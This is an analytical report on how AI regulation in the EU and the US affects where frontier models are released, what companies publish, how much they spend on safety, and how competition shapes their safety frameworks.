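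## Do strict rules keep models out of a market, or spread to other countries?

Companies usually offer the same frontier model everywhere, though laws differ between countries. A company that faces strict rules in one market can release its model there late or never, or it can follow those rules in every country because two versions cost more than one. European rules have had both effects to some extent. Data protection and competition law have delayed AI products in Europe, while the AI Act's clearest effects so far have been on documents, some of which people outside Europe can also read.

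### When does each prediction hold?

Legal scholars call the worldwide spread of EU rules the Brussels effect. In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) argued that the EU can set standards for much of the world without a treaty or other countries' cooperation. To do this, it needs a large market, capable regulators and stricter rules than other places. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move away, such as sales to consumers, and companies must find it costly to treat each market separately.

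Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, split a company's response to strict rules into two decisions. The company first decides whether the regulated market is still worth serving. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant version elsewhere too. The fixed cost of complying doesn't affect the second decision, because the company pays it either way.

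Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year from a model, including $150 million from the EU. (These numbers are invented, but Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU's share of the world AI market was probably at least 15%.) Complying with a new EU rule costs $40 million, so the developer stays. It can sell the compliant version everywhere or spend another $30 million on a separate version for the rest of the world. If the compliant version would lose it 2% of its $850 million from other countries, or $17 million, it sells that version everywhere. If the loss would be 10%, or $85 million, it makes two versions. It would leave the EU if compliance cost more than $133 million in the first case or $120 million in the second, because its total cost of staying would then exceed its EU revenue.

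Whether a strict rule spreads or keeps a model out of a market depends largely on which stage of development it affects. If a rule changes how a company trains a model, offering a different version elsewhere means building the two separately from that point on, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking". This is expensive, so the company has a strong reason to offer one version everywhere or leave the market. By contrast, a company can cheaply switch off a feature in one country and keep it on elsewhere. Showing a safety document to foreign readers costs almost nothing, so documents should spread much more easily than restrictions on features.

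Whether rules spread also depends on the structure of the industry. The EU's chemicals law changed products around the world because chemical companies sell worldwide, but its rules on metals didn't, because that industry is mostly regional. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also spread. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58% of popular websites gave American users the GDPR's rights to delete their data and move it elsewhere.

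A company can also simply release a product later, which costs it only the sales it loses while it waits.

### Which products came late to the EU?

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 delays and absences mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

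The best-known cases include some consumer products as well as models:

| Product | What happened in the EU | Reason given | Law concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT** | Italy blocked it on 1 April 2023; it returned in late April | No legal basis for collecting personal data for training | Data protection |
| **Google's Bard** | Arrived on 13 July 2023, about two months after its wide release | Irish regulator wanted more information on privacy | Data protection |
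| **Claude 3 Opus** | Web app came 71 days late in 2024 | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Meta's multimodal Llama** | Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold it | "Unpredictable" regulation | Probably data protection |
| **Apple Intelligence** | Reached iPhones in spring 2025, about five months late | Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act | Competition |
| **Apple's Siri AI** | Missing from iPhones and iPads at its launch in September 2026 | Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act | Competition |

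Claude 3 Opus was the highest-ranked model in the world during part of its delay in the EU, according to GovAI. No top-ranked model was delayed in the UK. But developers in the EU could build on Claude 3 Opus from the day it was released, so a legal problem with the model itself is unlikely to explain the delay.

Meta's decision affected models that handle images and sound as well as text, and Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the company would also withhold future ones. heise online's *Meta* found it unclear which law was responsible, but the Irish Examiner's *Meta blames 'unpredictable' regulators* traced the decision to the GDPR. The GDPR is a more plausible cause than the AI Act, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models were still a year away and Meta had just had to stop training its models on EU users' Facebook and Instagram posts.

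According to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*, Meta still planned to release the same model in Britain, which has similar data protection law. The wording of the law therefore can't fully explain why Meta treated the EU and Britain differently. GovAI thinks EU regulators enforced their rules more aggressively and took longer to clarify how the rules applied to language models.

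Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four companies. This may be partly because it gave the Llama weights away, so it lost little by waiting. A company that charges for access loses revenue every day it keeps a model out of Europe.

The Siri case involves a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest technology platforms ("gatekeepers") to give rivals fair access. Apple complained in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that regulators had accepted none of its proposals for supporting other virtual assistants safely. These included an 18-month rollout plan, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026). A Commission spokesperson, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, replied that Apple had been "simply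 unable" to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards.

Outsiders can't easily tell who was being unreasonable, but the law involved was the one that sets the EU's gatekeeper requirements. Apple still planned to offer Siri AI in the EU on Macs and its Vision Pro headset, which aren't subject to the same requirements, according to 9to5Mac's *The new Siri won’t be available on iPhones in the EU* (2026). The AI Act and the GDPR don't exempt Macs, so neither can explain the difference between Macs and iPhones. According to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*, Britain got the new Siri on iPhones, while China didn't get it because Apple was still working through regulatory requirements there.

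The Siri dispute is a weak guide to frontier models, though, because it concerns how an assistant connects to a phone's operating system. A developer that sells a model through its own website doesn't face that problem.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. No clear case of delay seems to have emerged since enforcement began in August 2026, although four months is a short time. Copyright rules could become another barrier. Markeviciute (2026) warns in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that advanced models could become harder to get if officials apply the result of the EU's current copyright review too rigidly.

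### Have the delays become shorter?

Delays have become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests this is because the companies now have experienced compliance teams and more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators have clarified how data protection law applies. These explanations fit Siegmann and Anderljung's account, in which a company is more likely to stay in the EU if it earns more there or can comply more cheaply. The decline continued after the AI Act's duties took effect, which weakens the argument that the Act causes late releases.

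It is harder to say whether the remaining delays have become shorter, because GovAI's percentages combine late releases with ones that never happened, and the cases in the table are too few and too different to show a trend. Bard's delay was about two months, while Apple has given no release date for Siri AI on European iPhones.

Some of the most capable models of 2026 were restricted everywhere, and comparing regions can miss those restrictions. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos. GovAI thinks American national security concerns may now limit Europeans' access more than regulation does, especially since a US order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 worldwide.

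### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's block on ChatGPT in April 2023 gave economists an unusual chance to study its effects, because programmers had no time to prepare for losing the tool. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They measured how activity changed between the four working days from 27 to 30 March and the four from 3 to 6 April. They then compared the change in Italy with the change in Austria, France and Spain, to remove the effects of anything common to all four countries, such as the approach of Easter.

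Overall, the ban had no significant effect on output. About 23% of users did some productive work on GitHub on an average day, and the estimated effect was an increase of 0.6 percentage points (standard error 0.8). But less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days. Project owners also accepted more of their suggested edits. The output of experienced users didn't change significantly, although there was weak evidence that they resolved fewer reported problems.

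ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing beginners down, or ChatGPT may just have distracted them, and the data can't show which. The result is also from early 2023, when ChatGPT was much worse at coding than current models are.

An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), had nearly the opposite message. Using data on about 8,000 users, it reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% for two business days, then recovered. The 50% refers to releases of finished software by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Such a user published a release on only about 2.4% of days, and the ban reduced this by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of the same users' activity didn't change significantly.

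The 2024 version deserves more weight because it replaces the earlier paper, has a larger sample, and relies less on one rare event for its main results. Still, the main finding changed so much between versions that neither supports a confident claim about how much the ban harmed Italy.

Many people also got around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose suddenly, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. The study therefore estimates the effect of losing easy access to one chatbot for a few days.

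A sudden ban can show how much people depend on a tool at that moment, but not the effect of a law like the AI Act, which gives companies months or years of notice. With that much time, a developer can change its product before release, and its customers can find alternatives. The study also measures only coding, so it can't be used to compare lost output with any gain in privacy. The most useful evidence about companies is that OpenAI responded to the regulator's concerns and returned to Italy within four weeks, so it evidently considered the market worth the effort.

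### What do companies apply worldwide?

The American companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice made commitments about the models they offer in the EU, but this is a Brussels effect only if they also behave differently elsewhere. Their safety testing probably does change elsewhere to some extent. Americans and Europeans mostly use the same models, so a test that a company runs to satisfy the AI Office also covers the American product.

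The spread of EU rules is easier to see in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how its practices align with legal requirements, including California's SB 53 and the EU Code. The document is both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the more detailed framework for the EU.

The combined document defines severe harm partly by California's figures for deaths and damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which is on the EU's list of risks but not California's. Americans can therefore read how OpenAI handles a risk that no state requires it to cover, though in little detail. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and, unlike with the other risks, doesn't describe levels of capability that would call for stronger safeguards.

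Other parts of the framework still depend on location. An American company is responsible for complying with SB 53, and an Irish one for complying with the Code. OpenAI promises to update a model report if new evidence undermines its safety case, but only for models subject to the EU AI Act. Those will include most of the models Americans use, so Americans may benefit from the updates, but California might have trouble enforcing a promise made only for the EU.

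The new document may also have narrowed what California can enforce. OpenAI describes it as meeting "baseline legal requirements" and keeps its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about a promise in the older document. OpenAI now designates the new one as its framework under SB 53, so it could argue that promises found only in the old one are voluntary again. A court might disagree, especially since OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices.

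State laws can have a similar effect within the United States. California, New York and Illinois regulate developers that serve their residents, even if they are based elsewhere. About a fifth of Americans live in these three states, so few developers would stop serving them to avoid publishing a framework. Once a developer publishes its framework online, people in other states and countries can read it too.

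### What have governments copied?

Governments can also copy each other's rules, whether or not companies have changed their conduct. The clearest examples are among American states. Illinois's law closely follows California's and New York's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

OpenAI encourages states to copy one another's AI safety laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, argues that matching state laws can create a de facto national standard. Lehane wants these laws to include safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. Siegmann and Anderljung anticipated this kind of lobbying, because a company that already complies with a rule in one place loses little if other places adopt it. But Lehane also warns states against adding much else, so matching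 laws could spread a minimum standard while discouraging any state from exceeding it.

It is less clear that American states copied the EU. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals, including six state bills, the EU Code and the Seoul pledge. All nine include a published safety framework, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. But companies were publishing frameworks in 2023, well before the Code existed, so the EU and the states may both have copied what companies were already doing. CSIS notes that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice.

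The differences support this explanation. The states didn't adopt the EU's lower compute threshold or its broader list of risks. Their threshold of 10^26 FLOPs came from President Biden's 2023 executive order. China has proposed the same number, so the American threshold has spread further than the European one.

The EU has had more influence on privacy law. Siegmann and Anderljung count six countries, including Japan and Argentina, that adopted rules similar to the GDPR within a few years. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) objects that countries often copy EU rules to keep access to its market, without much say from their own citizens or regard for local conditions. The objection is serious, but ITIF's evidence comes mainly from data privacy, and there is much less sign of pressure to copy EU rules on frontier AI.

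### Does information given only to the EU help anyone elsewhere?

Companies send much of the information the Code requires to the AI Office in confidence. For example, the office might read a model report and notice that a safeguard against cyberattacks works badly in Portuguese. If the company fixes the safeguard for all its customers, a hospital in Brazil becomes safer without learning about the problem, but the hospital gains nothing if the company only blocks the affected feature in the EU. A worldwide fix is more likely when the same safeguard protects every customer, since a separate European version would be extra work.

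Even then, the hospital can't use the confidential report to choose a safer supplier, and Brazilian officials can't rely on seeing it either. Other countries therefore benefit only if the AI Office finds a problem and the company fixes it worldwide, and there is no well-documented example of this yet.

The EU's public training-data summaries are also useful to people outside the EU. For example, a novelist in Chicago who suspects that a developer trained on her books can read them. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries by 7 August and estimated that about 20 models still lacked one.

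## Does regulation increase what companies spend on safety?

Regulation has almost certainly made frontier developers spend more on documents, tests and lawyers. It is much less clear that they spend more on safety overall, because none publishes a total and the partial figures can conflict.

### Why there is no reliable total

Companies don't list safety as a separate cost in their accounts, and they could reasonably disagree about what to include. Suppose a developer has 40 researchers working on alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developer intends), 60 engineers building filters against misuse, and 100 people in security. It could report 40 safety staff or 200, so a developer that wanted to look more committed could raise its figure without hiring anybody. The security team stops criminals from stealing a dangerous model, but it also protects trade secrets, so the company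 would pay for much of this work anyway. An engineer who stops a coding agent from deleting a customer's files improves both safety and reliability.

Outsiders therefore rely on partial measures. Most of the current figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and the company survey behind it.

| Measure | Recent evidence | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety staff** | Z.ai reports at least ten; OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta name teams but give no numbers | Whether these people can delay a release |
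| **Share of computing power** | No regular figures | How much a given kind of safety work needs |
| **Published research** | 24 papers from nine companies in January–May 2026 | Unpublished work, and whether the company uses the results |
| **Testing time** | Two companies gave an outside evaluator more than two weeks | The company's own tests, and what it does with the results |
| **Outside evaluators** | Meta named eight, Google DeepMind three | How independent they are and how much access they get |

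The survey included a question about the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each safety team. Only Z.ai, which has one of the lower grades in the index, gave a number. Its team works on product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

The two companies in the table reported the longest continuous access they gave any outside evaluator before release. The next longest answer available was more than three weeks, so the true figure was presumably between two and three weeks. That is less than the four weeks that the EU's Code of Practice recommends.

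Counting the evaluators a company names can give a misleading picture of its outside testing. Meta's eight evaluators include Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025. Anthropic named only Britain's AI Security Institute and referred readers to its system cards for the rest, so a count would make its model look less tested than Meta's. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers, though it says the payment never depends on their conclusions.

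According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the companies ran a human uplift trial on its flagship model in the index. In such a trial, some people attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and others attempt it without. These trials take a lot of time and money, so their absence may be a better sign of how much companies invest in safety than the number of evaluators.

### The AI Safety Index

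The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the index's fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. A company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas.

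Most of the evidence is public, and the rest comes from the survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

| Company | Overall grade | Safety papers, January 2023 to May 2026 | Support for outside safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | 46 | Fellowships; usually $1,000 in model credits |
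| **OpenAI** | C | 28 | $7.5 million to one alignment fund; up to $1,000 in model credits |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | 40 | $5–15 million a year |
| **Meta** | D+ | 9 | No program found |
| **Z.ai** | D− | 0 | No program found |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D− | 4 | No program found |
| **xAI** | F | 0 | No program found |
| **DeepSeek** | F | 0 | No program found |
| **Mistral** | F | 0 | No program found |

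The last two columns come closest to measuring investment, and they show a large gap between three American developers and everyone else. Nationality doesn't fully explain the gap, since xAI is American and has no papers on the list. Chinese companies and Mistral also help outside researchers, at little extra cost, by publishing model weights that anyone can study.

The grades are a poor guide to spending, partly because they also cover military contracts, whistleblower policies and whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The institute organised that statement itself. It acknowledges that it can't easily tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On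 Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

The AI Act covers Mistral, which ranks last, but it also covers the American companies at the top of the table when they sell in Europe. Mistral's position therefore doesn't show that European regulation has failed, because the ranking can't separate the Act's effect from differences in size, money and company culture.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

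In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than all humans combined. It voluntarily made an unusually specific promise to give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

Less than a year later, about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never kept the promise. They said its leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, even though the team never got close to 20%. A New Yorker investigation later put the share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

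According to Quartz, one source said OpenAI hadn't made clear whether it had promised the team 20% of its computing power each year or 5% a year for four years. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power in July 2023, the team could expect 20 units a year under the first reading but only 5 under the second. If OpenAI's total had since tripled, those 5 units would have been only 1.7% of it. The reported share therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the weaker version of its promise. The refused requests are better evidence that the team didn't get what it needed.

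The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune (2024) named eight other departures by August. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into broader research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024). Yet the index counts 12 OpenAI safety papers in 2024, up from two in 2023. Papers often appear months after the work is done, so the count can rise in the same year a company dissolves a major safety team.

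Nobody could enforce OpenAI's 2023 promise on computing power. Today, California could enforce a similar promise if OpenAI included it in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53. But SB 53 doesn't require frameworks to include a figure for computing power, so a company could announce a pledge in a blog post and leave it out of its framework. Even an enforceable pledge would need to specify the total, the period and who measures it.

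### Which rules require resources?

Measure 8.2 of the EU Code is the clearest legal counterpart to OpenAI's promise. A company that signs the Code agrees that its management will oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for systemic risk. These resources must be "appropriate" to the risk, but the Code sets no minimum amount or share of the budget. The European Commission's October 2026 report on interpreting the commitment covers resources in less depth than responsibilities, which the Commission considers most in need of clarification.

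Commitment 9 also requires companies to provide enough resources for incident reporting, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* shows. An appendix requires adequate staff, engineering support and computing power for model evaluations so that, for example, evaluators can repeat a test if a software bug ruins the first attempt. A company could comply with all these rules without publishing what it spends.

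Other duties cost money indirectly. The Code's security rules cover outside attackers comparable to a team of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend on an operation. To protect unreleased weights from such a team, a company has to control access, encrypt the weights and check the backgrounds of people with access. The company is exempt for any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. The American state laws require documents and incident reports, and Illinois adds an annual audit from 2028, but none sets a minimum safety budget.

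Government pressure can also lead companies to commit resources without a law. Anthropic, for example, promised computing power for US officials' tests, though it didn't say how much either.

### How much does compliance cost?

Published estimates of compliance costs mostly concern AI systems other than frontier models. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000–7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4%, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification. High-risk systems include those used to screen job applicants. The 4% figure can't be applied to frontier models, because the estimate predates the duties for general-purpose models and the cost of writing a safety framework doesn't rise in proportion to the cost of training.

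A rough calculation with invented numbers gives a sense of scale. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion employs 50 people on frameworks, reports and required tests, at $600,000 each a year, and spends another $10 million on outside evaluators and auditors. Compliance then costs $40 million a year, or 0.2% of revenue. If a new model would add $5 billion a year in sales, a review that delays it by two weeks defers about $190 million in sales, nearly five times the annual cost of compliance.

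Lost time is therefore probably the largest burden that regulation can place on a big developer. The paperwork would be a greater burden for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold. The same $40 million would be 8% of its revenue, although it might manage with a smaller team.

### Does compliance add to safety work or displace it?

If a law makes a company run a useful test it would otherwise skip, the cost of compliance is safety spending. A report on a test the company had already run adds much less to safety, and writing it leaves researchers less time for the next test. Suppose such reports take up a tenth of a 50-person safety team's time. The company can hire five more people, which raises spending by 10% and keeps the amount of research the same, or hire nobody and do 10% less research for the same spending.

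There is little evidence on whether compliance adds to safety spending or displaces other safety work. Responsible-AI staff have used new laws to argue for bigger budgets, which suggests that some of the money is additional. There is also no sign that compliance has displaced published research. The nine companies produced 41 safety papers in 2025 and 24 in the first five months of 2026, a pace of about 58 a year. But part of the rise may come from a change in who counted the papers, because the institute's staff extended a list that an independent researcher had kept until July 2025.

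The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to stop if risks became too high. In its first framework, Google DeepMind said it "would put on hold" development or deployment in certain circumstances. In the second version, it said only that its response might involve a pause, and the third contained no such commitment. Meta replaced "Stop" at its highest threshold with "Develop with Mitigations".

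A pause would cost a developer far more than writing a longer document, so promises to pause were probably among the most expensive in the frameworks. The laws may not have caused the changes, and some companies cited competitors as the reason. But neither SB 53 nor the similar laws in New York and Illinois require a company to promise a pause.

### What people who resigned said about priorities

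Former employees have seen decisions that budget figures would not show. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, judged current models low-risk but personally put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Anthropic's August risk report had also called the risk of catastrophe from its models low.

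David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI bears more directly on regulation because he worked on the kinds of document that SB 53 requires. These included the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. He objected to the practice of releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening its safeguards, because failures become more serious as models become more capable. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he wanted companies to draw more on safety expertise from other fields, and develop better science before building significantly more capable systems.

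OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. It also said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. That claim has some support, since Fortune reported that OpenAI said in August it had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. But that pause followed a serious failure, which is the pattern Robinson criticised.

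People who resign in protest aren't representative of employees, and neither man's account shows that safety budgets fell. Robinson's complaint was mostly about pace and care. A company could double its safety staff and still give them too little time before each launch, so a law that raised spending might not have changed his mind.

### Evidence from American mines

Mining provides better evidence that disclosure can change what companies do. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* describes this as one of several provisions that have little to do with reforming Wall Street.

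The records were already public elsewhere, so the rule changed only where investors would see them. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners were registered with the SEC to other mines. As in the study of Italy's ChatGPT ban, the unaffected group shows what would probably have happened without the rule, if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

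After the rule, SEC-registered owners' mines had fewer injuries and safety citations than the comparison suggested they would have had without it. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports that in an earlier version of the study, which covered 151 registered owners, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Labor productivity also fell, as one would expect if miners spent more time on precautions, so owners probably paid for at least some of the improvement. Stock-market reactions and mutual-fund holdings suggest that investors had become more aware of mine safety.

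The result may not carry over to frontier AI, mainly because government inspectors issue citations to mines, whereas AI developers choose most of their own tests and describe the results themselves. A developer can therefore improve its published record by testing less or writing more vaguely, which would do little to improve a mine's citation record.

Mine injuries are also frequent enough for investors to compare one year with the next. AI catastrophes are rare or have never happened, so a developer with a clean record may be careful or just lucky. A mine accident can close a site and cost its owner money, while many of the losses from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, so investors have less reason to press for precautions.

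AI incidents short of catastrophe are a closer match to mine safety. If developers had to include monitoring failures in their annual financial reports, investors could follow the figures as they do for mines. The effect would be hard to measure, though, because there are only a few frontier developers and a national rule would probably cover all the American ones, leaving no good comparison group.

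## How much do competition and business model explain?

Companies subject to different laws also have different customers and rivals, and those differences could explain much of what looks like an effect of regulation. For example, a Chinese developer may publish its model weights to win foreign users, and an American one may weaken a safety promise because it fears falling behind its rivals.

### Who buys the model

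In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high as the rest. Wan and colleagues used a simple rule to sort the companies. A company counts as business-facing if it offers its flagship model only through a programming interface, which other firms use to build products. It counts as consumer-facing if it has only a mobile app, and as a hybrid if it has both. The published scores imply these averages:

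| Main customers | Companies | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Businesses** | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Amazon | 68 | 39–95 |
| **Both** | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI | 30 | 14–46 |
| **Consumers** | Meta, Midjourney | 23 | 14–31 |

The gap was widest on how companies build their models, including the training data and computing power they use. Business-facing companies earned around five times as many points in this area as the others. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because a firm that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks. IBM advertises its Granite models by contrasting them with models trained on pirated data, and it was the only company to disclose its sources of licensed data. Someone choosing an image app has much less use for that information.

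But the comparison probably overstates the effect of business customers. All four business-facing companies wrote their own reports for the index, which usually goes with a higher score, but so did Google, OpenAI and Meta, which averaged only 36. The index also gives a point to a company that says it lacks certain information and names who has it. This helps companies like IBM and Writer, which often don't know how their customers' users use the models. One company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, so the sample may leave out the more secretive business-facing companies.

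The high average also depends on three companies far from the frontier. The fourth company, Amazon, scored about the same as Google. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Writer put its model at $7–8 million. A frontier developer would learn little from how IBM and Writer built these models, so the two companies lose little by explaining it. Developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models that probably used the most of it. Distance from the frontier may therefore explain the high scores at least as well as selling to businesses does.

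Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee transparency. IBM and AI21 Labs, which published the weights of their scored models, averaged about 81 on the index. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, the three best-known open-weight developers in the index, averaged about 30, below the average of 35 for companies with closed models. Anyone who downloads DeepSeek's weights can test the model but can't learn from them what data DeepSeek used or how it handles misuse after release.

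### What can a buyer demand?

A large customer can put almost anything in a contract, including demands that the law doesn't allow a regulator to make. SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, but a hospital choosing a model might care more about whether the developer keeps patients' records, how long the same version will stay available and who pays if a copyright holder sues. The hospital can refuse to buy until it gets good answers.

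AI companies probably get some security audits because their customers want them. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification, two common outside checks of a company's information security. SB 53 requires neither, but large companies often ask their software suppliers for them.

Buyers are a poor substitute for a regulator. What a developer tells one customer may stay confidential, and a small customer usually has to accept standard terms. A hospital that buys a model also has little reason to pay for safeguards that mostly protect strangers.

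### Promises that depend on rivals

Competition affects safety frameworks more directly, because some let a company take its rivals' safeguards into account. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports explicit or implicit references to this idea at six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has one of the clearest provisions for responding to competitors. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires for its own models. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

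Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses similar reasoning to decide whether a model's remaining risk from misuse is acceptable. It says that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Unlike OpenAI's clause, this one doesn't require Google to announce that it has relied on a rival's weak safeguards or to stay safer than the rival.

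These clauses make some sense. If a terrorist can already get help from an unprotected model, another company's safeguards prevent much less harm but still cost money and block some legitimate requests.

The argument is weak for accidents, because they increase with the number of users. Suppose a rival has 10 million users and no safeguards, and its model's bad medical advice seriously harms 10 users per million. A second company has 90 million users, and its safeguards reduce the rate to one per million. In total, 190 people are harmed. If the second company drops its safeguards because the rival has none, the total rises to 1,000.

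The company would also have to know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger safeguards without being certain that the model needed them. A company losing customers to a rival has a reason to treat thin evidence as grounds for weaker safeguards instead. Disclosure laws could help, since better public reports would make it harder to misjudge a rival's safeguards.

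Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If ten successive releases each raise total risk by 5%, which might look negligible, the risk ends up 63% higher. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the rival limits this problem, because two companies that made the same promise couldn't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But the least careful company would still determine how far the others could lower theirs.

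Regulation probably didn't cause these competitor clauses. OpenAI's and Google's first frameworks, from 2023 and 2024, didn't have them. Both companies added them in early 2025, before the relevant duties in the EU or California applied. The framework OpenAI wrote for those two jurisdictions in 2026 has no competitor clause. In it, OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless added safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI still decides what level is acceptable.

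### Anthropic's revision of its scaling policy

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions specified the safeguards required at each capability level and implied that Anthropic would pause if a model reached a level before its safeguards were ready. The new version dropped that commitment and separated what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

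Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also has to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests didn't show that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies produced results, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that called its own highest security standard "currently not possible".

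The central argument, made in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

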